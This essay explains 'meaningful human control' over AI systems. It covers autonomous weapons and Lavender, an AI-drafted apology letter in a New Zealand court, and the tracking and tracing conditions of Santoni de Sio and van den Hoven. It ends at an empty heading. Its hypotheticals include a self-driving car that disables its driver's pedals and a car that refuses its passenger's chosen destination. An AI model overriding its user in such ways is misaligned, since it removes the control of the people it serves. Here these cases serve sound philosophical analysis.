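# Meaningful human control over AI outputs, from weapons to self-expression

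## Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should govern what an AI system does in a way that leaves them properly responsible for it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase in 2013, and researchers have since applied it to cars, medical tools and AI in general. Its main point is that having a person present is not enough, because someone can sit at the controls and approve whatever comes up on the screen while controlling very little.

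Reports about the Israeli army's Lavender system illustrate the worry about weapons. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on unnamed intelligence officers, described it as an AI-based system that the army used to mark people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, Abraham writes that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the system had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to check that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed this account, and Fortune (2024) reported the officers' claims without verifying them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the law blog Opinio Juris, treats the two versions as partly compatible. It says the ethical and legal problem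 arises after the system first identifies a target, and concerns whether an analyst really vets that target before it goes to the team that handles the strike.

A much smaller case came before a court in Christchurch, New Zealand, in February 2026. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* reported that a woman who had burned down the house she rented offered two letters of apology, one to the judge and one for the victims. Curious, Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to draft a letter of remorse. He concluded that the defendant's letters were AI-generated, "albeit with tweaks around the edges", according to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*. She admitted using AI to help. Her lawyer said that some defendants cannot find the right words, and the prosecutor accepted that using AI did not mean she felt no remorse. Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using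 AI to write apology letters* recorded that Gilbert did not think poorly of her for it and called AI "a good tool", but said that it "undermines the sentiments". He took 5% off the sentence for remorse where her lawyer had asked for 10%, a difference of a little over two months in prison on his starting point of 45 months.

In each case a system produced something, a person passed it on, and other people had to ask how far the result was that person's own doing. With Lavender, the fear is that nobody properly weighed a decision to kill. In Christchurch, by contrast, everyone knew who was responsible for the letters, but the judge doubted whether they showed anything about her. The same doubt arises well beyond courtrooms, since people now use chatbots for love letters, wedding vows and breakup texts, as Associated Press' *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026) reported.

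An AI output is anything an AI system produces, such as a label, a recommendation, a text, an image or an action. Lavender's outputs were labels on people. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request, called a prompt. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps without asking for approval at each one.

### The responsibility gap

The problem behind the phrase "meaningful human control" is older than the phrase. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from a rule most people accept, that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual describes what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results by using it. If the machine departs from its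 specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The same rule applies to a candle, though it has no written manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

A machine that learns while in use upsets this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The delay makes the executive miss a meeting and costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the program had changed since the lift left the factory, and nobody in the building chose the delay either. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does. This is the responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but it would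 be unfair to hold anyone responsible. He does not think society can realistically give up learning machines to avoid it.

Matthias's lift example is less convincing than his medical one. The lift's maker cannot foresee this particular delay but can surely foresee that a learning lift will sometimes keep people waiting, and Matthias grants in a footnote that a seller who fails to warn buyers of the dangers might be responsible for that. In the medical example, a program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers have tuned it so that it almost never misses a cancer. This leads to more false alarms, which can cost a healthy patient money and cause a great deal of distress. Matthias rejects the obvious remedy, having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program exists for places without such an expert.

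His reply works only where the expert is missing. Lavender's labels and the Christchurch letters went to a person who could have checked them, so the difficulty there is deciding how much checking, and what kind, makes it fair to hold that person responsible. Chatbots also fit only part of his description. Unlike the lift, most of them do not rewrite their own program between requests, but neither the developer nor the user can predict exactly what text a prompt will produce.

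### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and soldiers often describe a person's role in an automated process by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, selects a response and carries it out. Nathan Wood sets out the military usage in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026). A human in the loop has a direct role in the system's decisions, like a doctor who reads a program's suggested diagnosis before making one. A human on the loop lets the system run but can override it at any time, like a driver who supervises a car that steers itself. Nobody can guide or stop an off-the-loop system after its release.

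Some artillery shells have selected targets without human supervision for years. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes shells that search an area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match, which might be a tractor or a school bus. The commander chooses the area shortly before firing and cannot intervene afterward.

These labels describe a person's position but not what the person knows or does there. The officers in Abraham's account were in the loop, and so was the Christchurch defendant, who asked for the text and chose to hand it in. A driver on the loop has the power to override the car but may not have time to use it.

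### Article 36 and its two premises

Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. In March 2013 a government minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less firm in its 2011 doctrine, where it called letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors "only a small technical step" and held that this could be legal.

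Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a human always sets some of the terms of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out very little. The group asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". An operator would need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. Wood credits the phrase to Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner.

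That November the group told diplomats in Geneva that a person in or on the loop does not guarantee such control. Its example was an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. By 2016 Moyes had put the case as two premises, both in a background paper, Article 36 (2016), and in one with the political scientist Heather Roff, Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*:

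1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
2. A human who simply presses a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

Very few governments would dispute the first premise. The second is more demanding. It is also the one that applies to many kinds of output outside war, because it concerns the state of mind of the person who approves the output.

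### Why "meaningful" stayed open

Neither premise specifies how much clarity or awareness is enough, and Moyes left this open on purpose. The word "meaningful" marks a threshold that states still have to define, and he and Roff called the result "a space for discussion and negotiation". He told critics who found the word vague that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until someone spelled out what control had to include. He preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context and "effective" concerns outcomes. It also suggests human meaning rather than an administrative or technical test.

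Roff and Moyes did list what strengthens human control over any technology:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene
- accountability.

The Christchurch letters largely meet the criteria on this list. The defendant knew what the letters were for, could change or discard them before anyone else read them, and had to answer for them in court. The judge still said that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" in deciding whether remorse is genuine. A list written to keep people answerable for the use of force may therefore leave out something that matters when the output is meant to show what a person feels.

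The phrase's openness helped it spread among governments. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why many states welcomed the phrase although they had not welcomed a ban. States could keep some autonomous functions in their weapons, people without technical training could follow the discussion, and nobody had to define "autonomy" first.

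The phrase also caused problems. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control of a whole weapon system and another might mean control of a single strike. With a chatbot, control could similarly mean control of the model, of the wording of one letter, or of the decision to send it. Wood complains that some readings require a human to take part or supervise while the system runs, which makes the phrase a disguised ban on fully autonomous systems.

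Diplomats have since moved towards other wordings. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, the United States feared that the phrase would invite scrutiny of its existing systems and slow down weapons valued for their speed, and it has promoted terms such as "appropriate care". Roff also came to doubt the phrase. She thought people had begun to read it as physical control of the weapon, which can make an older, more harmful weapon seem preferable just because a human pushes the button. In 2025 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons was using "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states found the earlier term too political, but does not see the change as a rejection of the idea behind it.

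On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules will be legally binding, and the talks will run until 2028. Other outlets presented the result as a failure to win a mandate for a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

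### Cars, medicine and AI in general

The phrase moved into civilian fields because the same difficulties arise there. Abbink and colleagues describe three. The first is speed. A partly automated car may return control to its driver too late for the driver to react. The second is opacity. Even the designers of a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, may be unable to explain why it produced a given output. The third is the number of people involved. A car's behaviour on the road depends on its maker, its driver and whoever wrote the traffic rules, and after an accident each can blame the others.

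Medicine and hiring pose a further difficulty because the system often only advises. A diagnostic tool may amplify an existing bias in how doctors treat patients, and a recruitment program may steer a manager towards some candidates even though the manager signs every decision. The manager's position resembles that of Article 36's operator with the fire button, but the manager usually has more information than the operator, who sees only a light.

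Abbink and colleagues say plainly that more human control is not always better. Self-driving cars, for example, can't be impaired by alcohol. If machines cause fewer road deaths than people do, then keeping a human at the wheel for the sake of responsibility means more people die, and anyone who asks for control has to explain why it is worth those deaths. They also distinguish two ideals that the phrase "meaningful human control" tends to conflate. The first is that an individual should keep control and moral responsibility inside a complicated technical system. The second is the political ideal that society should steer the development of technology and not merely adapt to it. The first can be met without the second, as when a driver has excellent control of a car that the public never wanted on its roads.

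Another worry is that generative AI takes expression out of its users' control even when they read and approve every word. Philosophers now approach such questions with a theory that began in 2018, when Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wrote that policy-makers and designers still had no detailed account of what meaningful human control means. They proposed two necessary conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires that some human understands what the system does and knows they will answer for it.

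## Tracking: the system must respond to human reasons

The tracking condition requires a system to behave differently when the relevant facts or human reasons are different. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built it from two older philosophical theories, one about when people are responsible for their actions and one about what it takes to know something. They had weapons in mind first but meant their account to also cover self-driving cars and automated decisions based on machine learning.

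### Why the account starts from compatibilism

Everything a machine does has causes, and presumably so does everything a person does with it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for an act that has a complete causal explanation. Incompatibilists think not, because they believe responsibility requires a special power to make decisions that escape the influence of genes, brain, upbringing and circumstances. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians in this debate, believe that people have this power. Others, the free will sceptics, believe that nobody has it and that nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists reject the requirement and think people can be responsible for acts that have ordinary causes.

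Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose compatibilism because of what the other views imply about machines. If responsibility rests on a power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine may seem to end human responsibility for it. If the sceptics are right, there is no responsibility to protect. A compatibilist can say that a person remains responsible for some of the decisions a machine carries out but not others, and can then look for what distinguishes them.

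Libertarians could still hold a commander responsible for freely choosing to release a weapon, even though the weapon has no free will, so this argument against them is not decisive. Compatibilism does have one clear advantage for engineers, because compatibilists look for control in how a process leads to an act, and that process can include a machine.

Present-day compatibilists require rational control for responsibility, because people with a serious mental disorder may act on their own desires without being responsible for what they do. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume does not allow for this, since it counts an act as free if it comes from the person's own desires and not from outside force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their version of rational control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), but did not commit themselves to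 Fischer and Ravizza's account as a complete theory of responsibility.

### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an act when the mechanism that leads to it is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. By "mechanism" they mean the process by which someone comes to act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

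To be responsive to reasons, a person must be able both to recognise a reason and to act on it. An agoraphobic may have only the first ability. Suppose someone in the street needs help that he could give without serious risk. He sees that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult, so it would be unfair to blame him as we would blame a neighbour who stayed indoors out of laziness.

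The lazy neighbour didn't respond to the reason this time either, but the two differ in how they would have behaved in other circumstances. The neighbour might have gone out for a friend, or for a stranger in greater danger, whereas the phobia would have kept the agoraphobic indoors in most such cases. Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the person could have brought those other circumstances about. The imagined cases only reveal a feature that the actual process already has, much as knowing that a glass would break if dropped tells us that it is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf.

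The mechanism must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. People make a mechanism their own by believing, with good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the process is random, so they remain responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this ownership requirement into their tracing condition, and the responsiveness requirement into tracking.

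Fischer and Ravizza were writing about what happens inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their account to weapons and cars by drawing on the view that human thinking can extend into the tools people use. If an autonomous system is part of the mechanism through which people act, we can ask whether the whole mechanism, including the machine, responds to reasons. That view of the mind is contested, but the tracking condition probably doesn't depend on it, because we can ask whether a car responds to its driver's reasons without believing that the car is part of the driver's mind.

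### Nozick's test for knowledge

To make "responds to reasons" more exact, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain knowledge.

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that this definition is not enough, and the 2018 paper gives an updated version of his kind of example. You are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and Federer is close to winning. You go to the kitchen for coffee and come back to see Federer serving for the match, so you switch off the television, believing that he is this year's champion. In fact rain stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was justified and turned out to be true, but you did not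 know that he had won.

Nozick proposed that a person S knows a proposition P when four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The television viewer fails condition 3. If Federer had gone on to lose after the rain, the viewer would still believe that he had won.

The "if" in the last two conditions is subjunctive, meaning it concerns what would happen. In elementary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so "if Federer lost, the viewer does not believe he won" would be true simply because Federer won. To test Nozick's conditional, we instead have to imagine that Federer lost and ask what the viewer would then have believed. The fourth condition similarly requires that S would still believe P if circumstances changed slightly but P remained true, so that S is not right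 merely by luck.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a soldier who relies on a sensor system to detect whether children are at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. A thermometer tracks the temperature in the same sense.

Whether tracking succeeds depends on an instrument's users as well as the instrument itself. In a footnote, the paper describes a cockpit fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. A crew that knows about the error can still use the gauge to keep track of the fuel, but a new crew that hasn't been told about it cannot.

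### The condition itself

Nozick's test concerns only facts. Control requires more, because a weapon could correctly identify everyone at a target and fire anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require a system to follow the relevant facts and also to follow and act on the moral reasons of the relevant people.

Suppose a commander calls off an attack because there are children at the target. If they were instead young men carrying explosives, the commander might have a reason to attack. A system that tracks the commander's reasons would detect the difference and change its behaviour accordingly. A system could fail to do this by mistaking the young men for children, or by identifying them correctly but not taking into account what the commander wants done in that case.

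The tracking condition is that a decision-making system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably" be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the final effects. The condition is necessary, so a system that fails it is outside meaningful human control even if it is efficient and serves a good cause. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it.

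The letters in the Christchurch arson case show how the test might apply to generative AI. Judge Gilbert had not committed the arson, but he could ask two AI tools for a letter of remorse just as the defendant could. A tool's wording depends on the prompt, and someone who felt no remorse would get much the same letter from the same prompt, so the tool alone does not track remorse. The defendant and the tool together might have tracked it, if she asked for the letter only because she was sorry and would have discarded or rewritten it if it misdescribed her feelings. As with the fuel gauge, the answer depends on what we count as part of the system.

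### The husky and the wolf

A system can give the right answers for a long time without tracking the right thing. The 2018 paper's example is a program that sorts photographs of huskies and wolves by their backgrounds. The wolves in its training photographs mostly stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program labels a photograph "wolf" when it detects snow.

Some invented numbers show why this is hard to notice:

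| Photographs (invented) | Number | Background | Program's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wolves | 50 | Snow | Wolf | 50 |
| Familiar huskies | 50 | Grass | Husky | 50 |
| New huskies | 10 | Snow | Wolf | 0 |
| New wolves | 10 | Grass | Husky | 0 |

The program scores 100 out of 100 on the familiar photographs, as would a program that recognised the animals, but it gets all the new ones wrong. A tester who added a single husky in snow to 99 familiar photographs would still measure 99% accuracy and could easily dismiss the mistake as bad luck.

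According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, such a program tracks the animals only if it labels a wolf "wolf", would still do so in a great variety of surroundings, and would not label a husky "wolf" in any of them. The snow rule meets the first requirement for the wolves it is actually shown but fails the other two.

The program did worse in the original experiment than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest. They write that it sorted new pictures "unfailingly" and then turned out to be using the snow. But in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 images, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

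The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They showed subjects ten of its predictions, including two mistakes: it had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky, and a husky in snow as a wolf. More than a third of the subjects still trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially once the subjects saw explanations of individual predictions.

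The philosophical point still holds after the correction, since it requires only that a system could be accurate without tracking human reasons. Unlike the invented version, the experiment also bears on the words "demonstrably and verifiably". It was small, but it suggests that examining a system's outputs, including its mistakes, is a poor way to verify what the system is responding to.

The tracking condition does not require a classifier to get every case right, which no real classifier does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow systems that work with probabilities, and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose, but they don't say how to set it. A program that mislabels one husky in a hundred is good enough for a photo album. The same error rate would be harder to justify in a system that identifies combatants, particularly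 if the errors all involved people in one kind of setting, as the program's errors all involve animals whose background does not match the training photographs.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to "relevant" human reasons but does not specify which people's reasons those are. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if it sometimes ignores its operator, as long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of a designer, a legislator or someone else involved.

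Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open which reasons a system should respond to, because the answer varies with the use. A self-driving car should obey all traffic laws and perhaps some unwritten customs, but not necessarily its owner's personal interpretation of them. A hospital robot should probably respond more to signs of distress than a shop robot should. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still satisfy the tracking condition on a road that keeps cyclists away from it.

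Which reasons are relevant is thus partly a moral question, so two people could agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it tracks them.

In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that orders human reasons from proximal to distal. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, repeats their example of a car that is about to steer right. The driver intends to leave the motorway so that she can get home early enough to sleep well and do her job properly the next day. Her intention to steer right is simple and proximal, meaning close to the act. Her plan to get home is more distal, and her professional ambitions are more distal still. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place the laws and norms of society even further along the scale than the driver's own plans.

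The scale was developed for dual-mode cars, which can be driven by a person or drive themselves under supervision. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, in its self-driving mode, hit a lorry. In one sense he had plenty of control, because the car responded to his proximal reasons and would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car had no adequate way of responding to that. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it did not detect that a driver who had left the controls alone for a long time was in no state to step in. If it had, it might have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

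Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, contrary to the common assumption that people lose control with every task a machine takes over. Their conclusion seems right for the Tesla. A car that could recognise the lorry, or the driver's inattention, would have served the driver's purposes better than one that relied on him to brake.

They also sketch a simple rule for how a car might choose among reasons. The car should set aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then act on the most proximal reason left. In their example, Lucy insists on driving herself home through fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck she has not seen. It then swerves around the wreck, because her wish to steer conflicts with her more distal wish to get home safely.

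A second driver, John, sees the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the law obliges drivers to help accident victims. The car responds to society's reasons over John's, so one can say that it is under meaningful human control, but not under John's. A claim that a system is "under control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose control.

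Another weakness of the rule is that a reason's distance from an act does not determine its importance. A plan to be home in time for a football match is more distal than the intention to brake for a cyclist, but the plan should not take priority. The rule gives the right result only if a still more distal norm, such as the duty not to injure people, overrides the plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration, which partly excuses this weakness.

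Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the deeper difficulty that reasons sometimes do not settle what to do, however carefully anyone weighs them. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might reasonably negotiate or punish. Giving each reason a number and adding the numbers would produce an answer, but the numbers would be made up.

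Writing is full of such choices. A letter of apology could begin in dozens of acceptable ways, and the user's reasons may favor none of them over the rest. If the tool picks one, tracking has not failed, because there was no decisive reason to track, but the user has not made the choice. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose view Kozlovski discusses, people shape who they are by committing to one option in these situations. If she is right, the choices that tracking leaves open are important for the person to keep.

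### Reasons people have and reasons people act on

The word "reason" is ambiguous. Veluwenkamp separates motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which actually count for or against an act. On the accounts he draws on, a motivating reason is a state of mind, a belief together with a desire, while a normative reason is a fact.

Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If the day turns out to be dry, she had no normative reason to take the umbrella, and Veluwenkamp would say she had a reason to leave it at home. She could also know that rain is coming but fail to see that this is a reason to take an umbrella.

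This distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons. The driver who steers right may be wrong about a proximal reason, that this is the way off the motorway, or about a distal one, that an early night will help her career. In either case, she has a motive but lacks the fact that would justify it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe their scale in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is the wrong choice, because the tracking condition owes much of its appeal to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, on which people lack control when they cannot respond to reasons. A standard example is a drug addict with an irresistible craving. She wants the high, believes the drug will provide it, and acts on these motivating reasons, but she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If that is why she lacks control,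 the theories must be about normative reasons, and so must a tracking condition that draws on them.

The argument is convincing about the addict but less clearly applies to machines, because the addict's problem is in how she responds to her own good reasons, whereas a machine adds a second link, between her and what the machine does. Kozlovski illustrates this with a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The addict has every normative reason not to go. Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse, although he thinks it should refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for a passenger who wants revenge.

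Veluwenkamp could reply that the gambler, as an addict, has already lost control, and that the car is only declining to serve his craving. The example is clearer if the passenger gambles recklessly but with a clear head. A car that drove him home for his own good would be responding to normative reasons, but few people would say that he was in control of it. Kozlovski discusses a proposal to set boundaries in advance, so that a car would refuse to drive onto lawns but would not evaluate its passenger's choice of destination. This seems sensible, though it works by having the car ignore some normative reasons.

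Veluwenkamp points out a drawback of his own reading. On some moral theories, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. Classical utilitarianism is an example: if an action would produce the most happiness, that is a reason for anybody to do it. On such a theory, a car's designer and its operator have exactly the same reasons, so we could not use the fact that the car tracks those reasons to determine which of the two is responsible for a crash.

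Veluwenkamp sees three ways out. Defenders of the framework can reject those moral theories, which would put them at odds with many philosophers. They can go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular, and look elsewhere for a justification. Or they can stop using tracking to decide who is responsible and use only tracing for that. He finds the last option most plausible. Tracking would then be a condition on how the system behaves, and would do little to identify who is responsible for that behaviour.

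### The commander who orders an unlawful attack

One case in the 2018 paper challenges all of these readings. A commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but she uses it anyway for military advantage and succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control. It does not respond to many important moral considerations, but it does respond to her reasons, wrong as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. They add that meaningful human control does not make a system good.

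Their verdict fits how we would judge her. She planned the attack, it went as planned, and she is to blame. The verdict fits less well with their own wording, since "moral reason" is an odd name for a wish to gain military advantage even if that means breaking the law. The verdict makes most sense if the reasons that count are the ones she acted on.

On the proximal-to-distal scale, the weapon responds to her order and to the strategic plan behind it, but not to the more distal norms of her society or the international community. So she controls the weapon, but those who made the law do not. This description usefully separates the two ideals that Abbink and colleagues distinguished, an individual's control over a machine and society's control over technology.

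The normative reading handles this case less well. The presence of civilians counts against the attack, but the weapon does not respond to it. If tracking means responding to such facts, the weapon fails the condition and so is not under meaningful human control. A commander who chose the weapon precisely because it cannot obey the law could then offer the perverse excuse that it was out of control.

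Veluwenkamp could answer in two ways. He can let tracing settle the commander's responsibility, as he prefers to do anyway. He could also appeal to Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that control requires the ability to respond to good reasons, but not that one always does so. Ordinary wrongdoers have that ability and still act badly. The weapon cannot respond to the presence of civilians, but the commander could have responded by not using it. Considered together up to the moment of launch, the commander and the weapon are responsive to normative reasons, and she is to blame because she ignored them.

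The second answer preserves the normative reading only by requiring the person, rather than the machine, to respond to reasons. It suggests that Veluwenkamp is right about what people need to be responsible, but that the motives and intentions in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale are a better guide to what a machine must follow for a particular person to control it.

### Tracking without a human in the decision

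Another objection to tracking is that a system could satisfy it with no human involved in a decision. The condition requires the system to respond to human moral reasons. If engineers could build a machine that reasoned about morality as people do, it could meet this condition while deciding everything by itself. "Human" would then describe the machine's kind of reasoning rather than a person in control of it.

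Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they never claimed that tracking was sufficient for meaningful human control. A separate condition, tracing, requires a human who understands the system and knows that others may hold them to account for it. They also deny that a system needs any general capacity for moral understanding. In their account, the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules must respond to human reasons, and much of that responsiveness can come from trained operators or from a road layout that keeps cyclists and self-driving cars apart.

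Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, without taking part in each decision, as someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of a room (Wood's example). They do not think a human must, in principle, decide on each attack shortly before it happens, though some opponents of autonomous weapons insist on this. But they judged that the robots of 2018 could not track human reasons well enough to start attacks unsupervised on an unpredictable battlefield.

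On these replies, the two conditions hold up together, but tracking alone does not put a person in control. How serious that is depends on the kind of reasons the machine tracks. A machine that followed only normative reasons would do the same thing whatever anyone wanted, so it could satisfy the tracking condition even if everyone who had ever had a say in it were dead. The problem is less serious for a machine that follows someone's intentions, because there must be a person who has them.

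## Tracing: some human must understand and own what the system does

Tracking leaves open whether anyone in particular is in control. The tracing condition is meant to ensure that someone is.

### The drunk driver

Philosophers already used the word "tracing" for a simpler problem. A driver hits someone when he is too drunk to think clearly or control the car. If we considered only his state at that moment, he would have an excuse. But he chose to start drinking while he was sober, knowing he would drive home, and his responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice.

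Tracing can also clear him if someone secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, because responsibility then leads back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a well-known example in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner for execution, or else all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility for the threat traces back to the captain, because he created Jim's dilemma. Jim resembles an operator whose screen shows only bad options that someone else designed.

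### The pilot and the collision-avoidance system

When a drunk driver crashes, the same person drank and drove, so what he knew while drinking counts against him. Tracing responsibility is harder when some people build a machine and others use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision-avoidance system of a modern airliner, which steers the plane away from nearby aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally let the system act, but they can override it, for example when the other plane's pilot has obviously overridden their own system.

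Suppose a pilot finds, too late to do anything about it, that the system will not let him prevent a collision. Van den Hoven had argued in earlier work that a pilot must check his working environment before he enters it, or have others inspect it for him, to find out whether it will let him fulfil his duties. A pilot who could have checked and did not is in the same position as the driver who drank.

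No pilot can check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he does his part and they don't do theirs, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check a system. A company would violate that duty if it sold a hospital a diagnostic program but kept the program's error rates secret.

### The condition itself

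According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system is under meaningful human control only if at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it meets both parts of this test:

- (a) The person "understands or is in the position to understand" what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

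Moral reactions include blame and resentment. Part (b) comes from Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement.

The same person must meet both parts because each is of little use without the other. Someone who knows about a danger may do nothing if they think it is another department's problem, and someone who feels responsible can't prevent a danger they don't know about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to find who is to blame after one.

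### The programmers and the commanders

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main example of failure, no one has bad intentions. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when it is safe. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires, so they conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

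The example does not quite fit the wording of the condition. The programmers are surely in a position to understand that others may blame them, even if they have not thought of it, so on a literal reading they meet both parts and there is no gap. The example needs the stricter version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use when they discuss the case. They ask whether anyone who can appreciate the machine's limits is also aware that others will attribute its behaviour to them. This version works as a test of whether a system is under control, but it would be a poor test of who deserves blame, since engineers could escape blame by never thinking about the matter.

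*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns technologies for managing crises, gives a more recent and looser version of the condition, in which a "responsible human or institution" can have the required understanding. This risks losing the point of the example. An army that employs both the programmers and the commanders might count as meeting the condition, even though the people who understand the system are not the ones who feel responsible for it.

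### Why a rule that names a culprit is not enough

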